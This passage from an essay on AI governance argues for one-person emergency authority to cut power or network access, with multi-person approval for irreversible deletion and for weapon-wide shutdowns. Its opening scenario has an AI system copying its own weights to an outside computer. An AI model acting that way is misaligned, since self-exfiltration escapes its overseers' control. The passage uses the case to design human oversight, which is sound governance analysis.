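Some decisions about AI cannot wait for a second approval. Suppose an AI system inside a company starts copying its own weights to an outside computer at one gigabyte a second. It would finish copying a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. If a second approver took ten minutes on average to reply, as in the earlier examples, the reply would come too late 19% of the time. Anyone on duty should therefore be able to cut the connection or the power without a second approval.

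That permission should cover only actions that others can reverse. Deleting the last copy of a model would also stop it, but nobody could restore the model if the alarm was false, so deletion should need approval from at least two people. The people who must approve a restart should include someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. Otherwise the chief executive could restart an improper project within hours of an employee halting it.

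Autonomous weapons are different because switching them off can itself help someone seize power. Forethought recommends a human-controlled remote off-switch that works even if the AI model misbehaves, which would help if the weapons ever attempted a coup. But in Davidson's example, the plotters win with 10% of the force because the other 90% does nothing, and anyone who could switch off that 90% could make sure of this. Each officer should therefore be able to stop only the weapons under their own command, and shutting down the whole force should require the consent of several officers.
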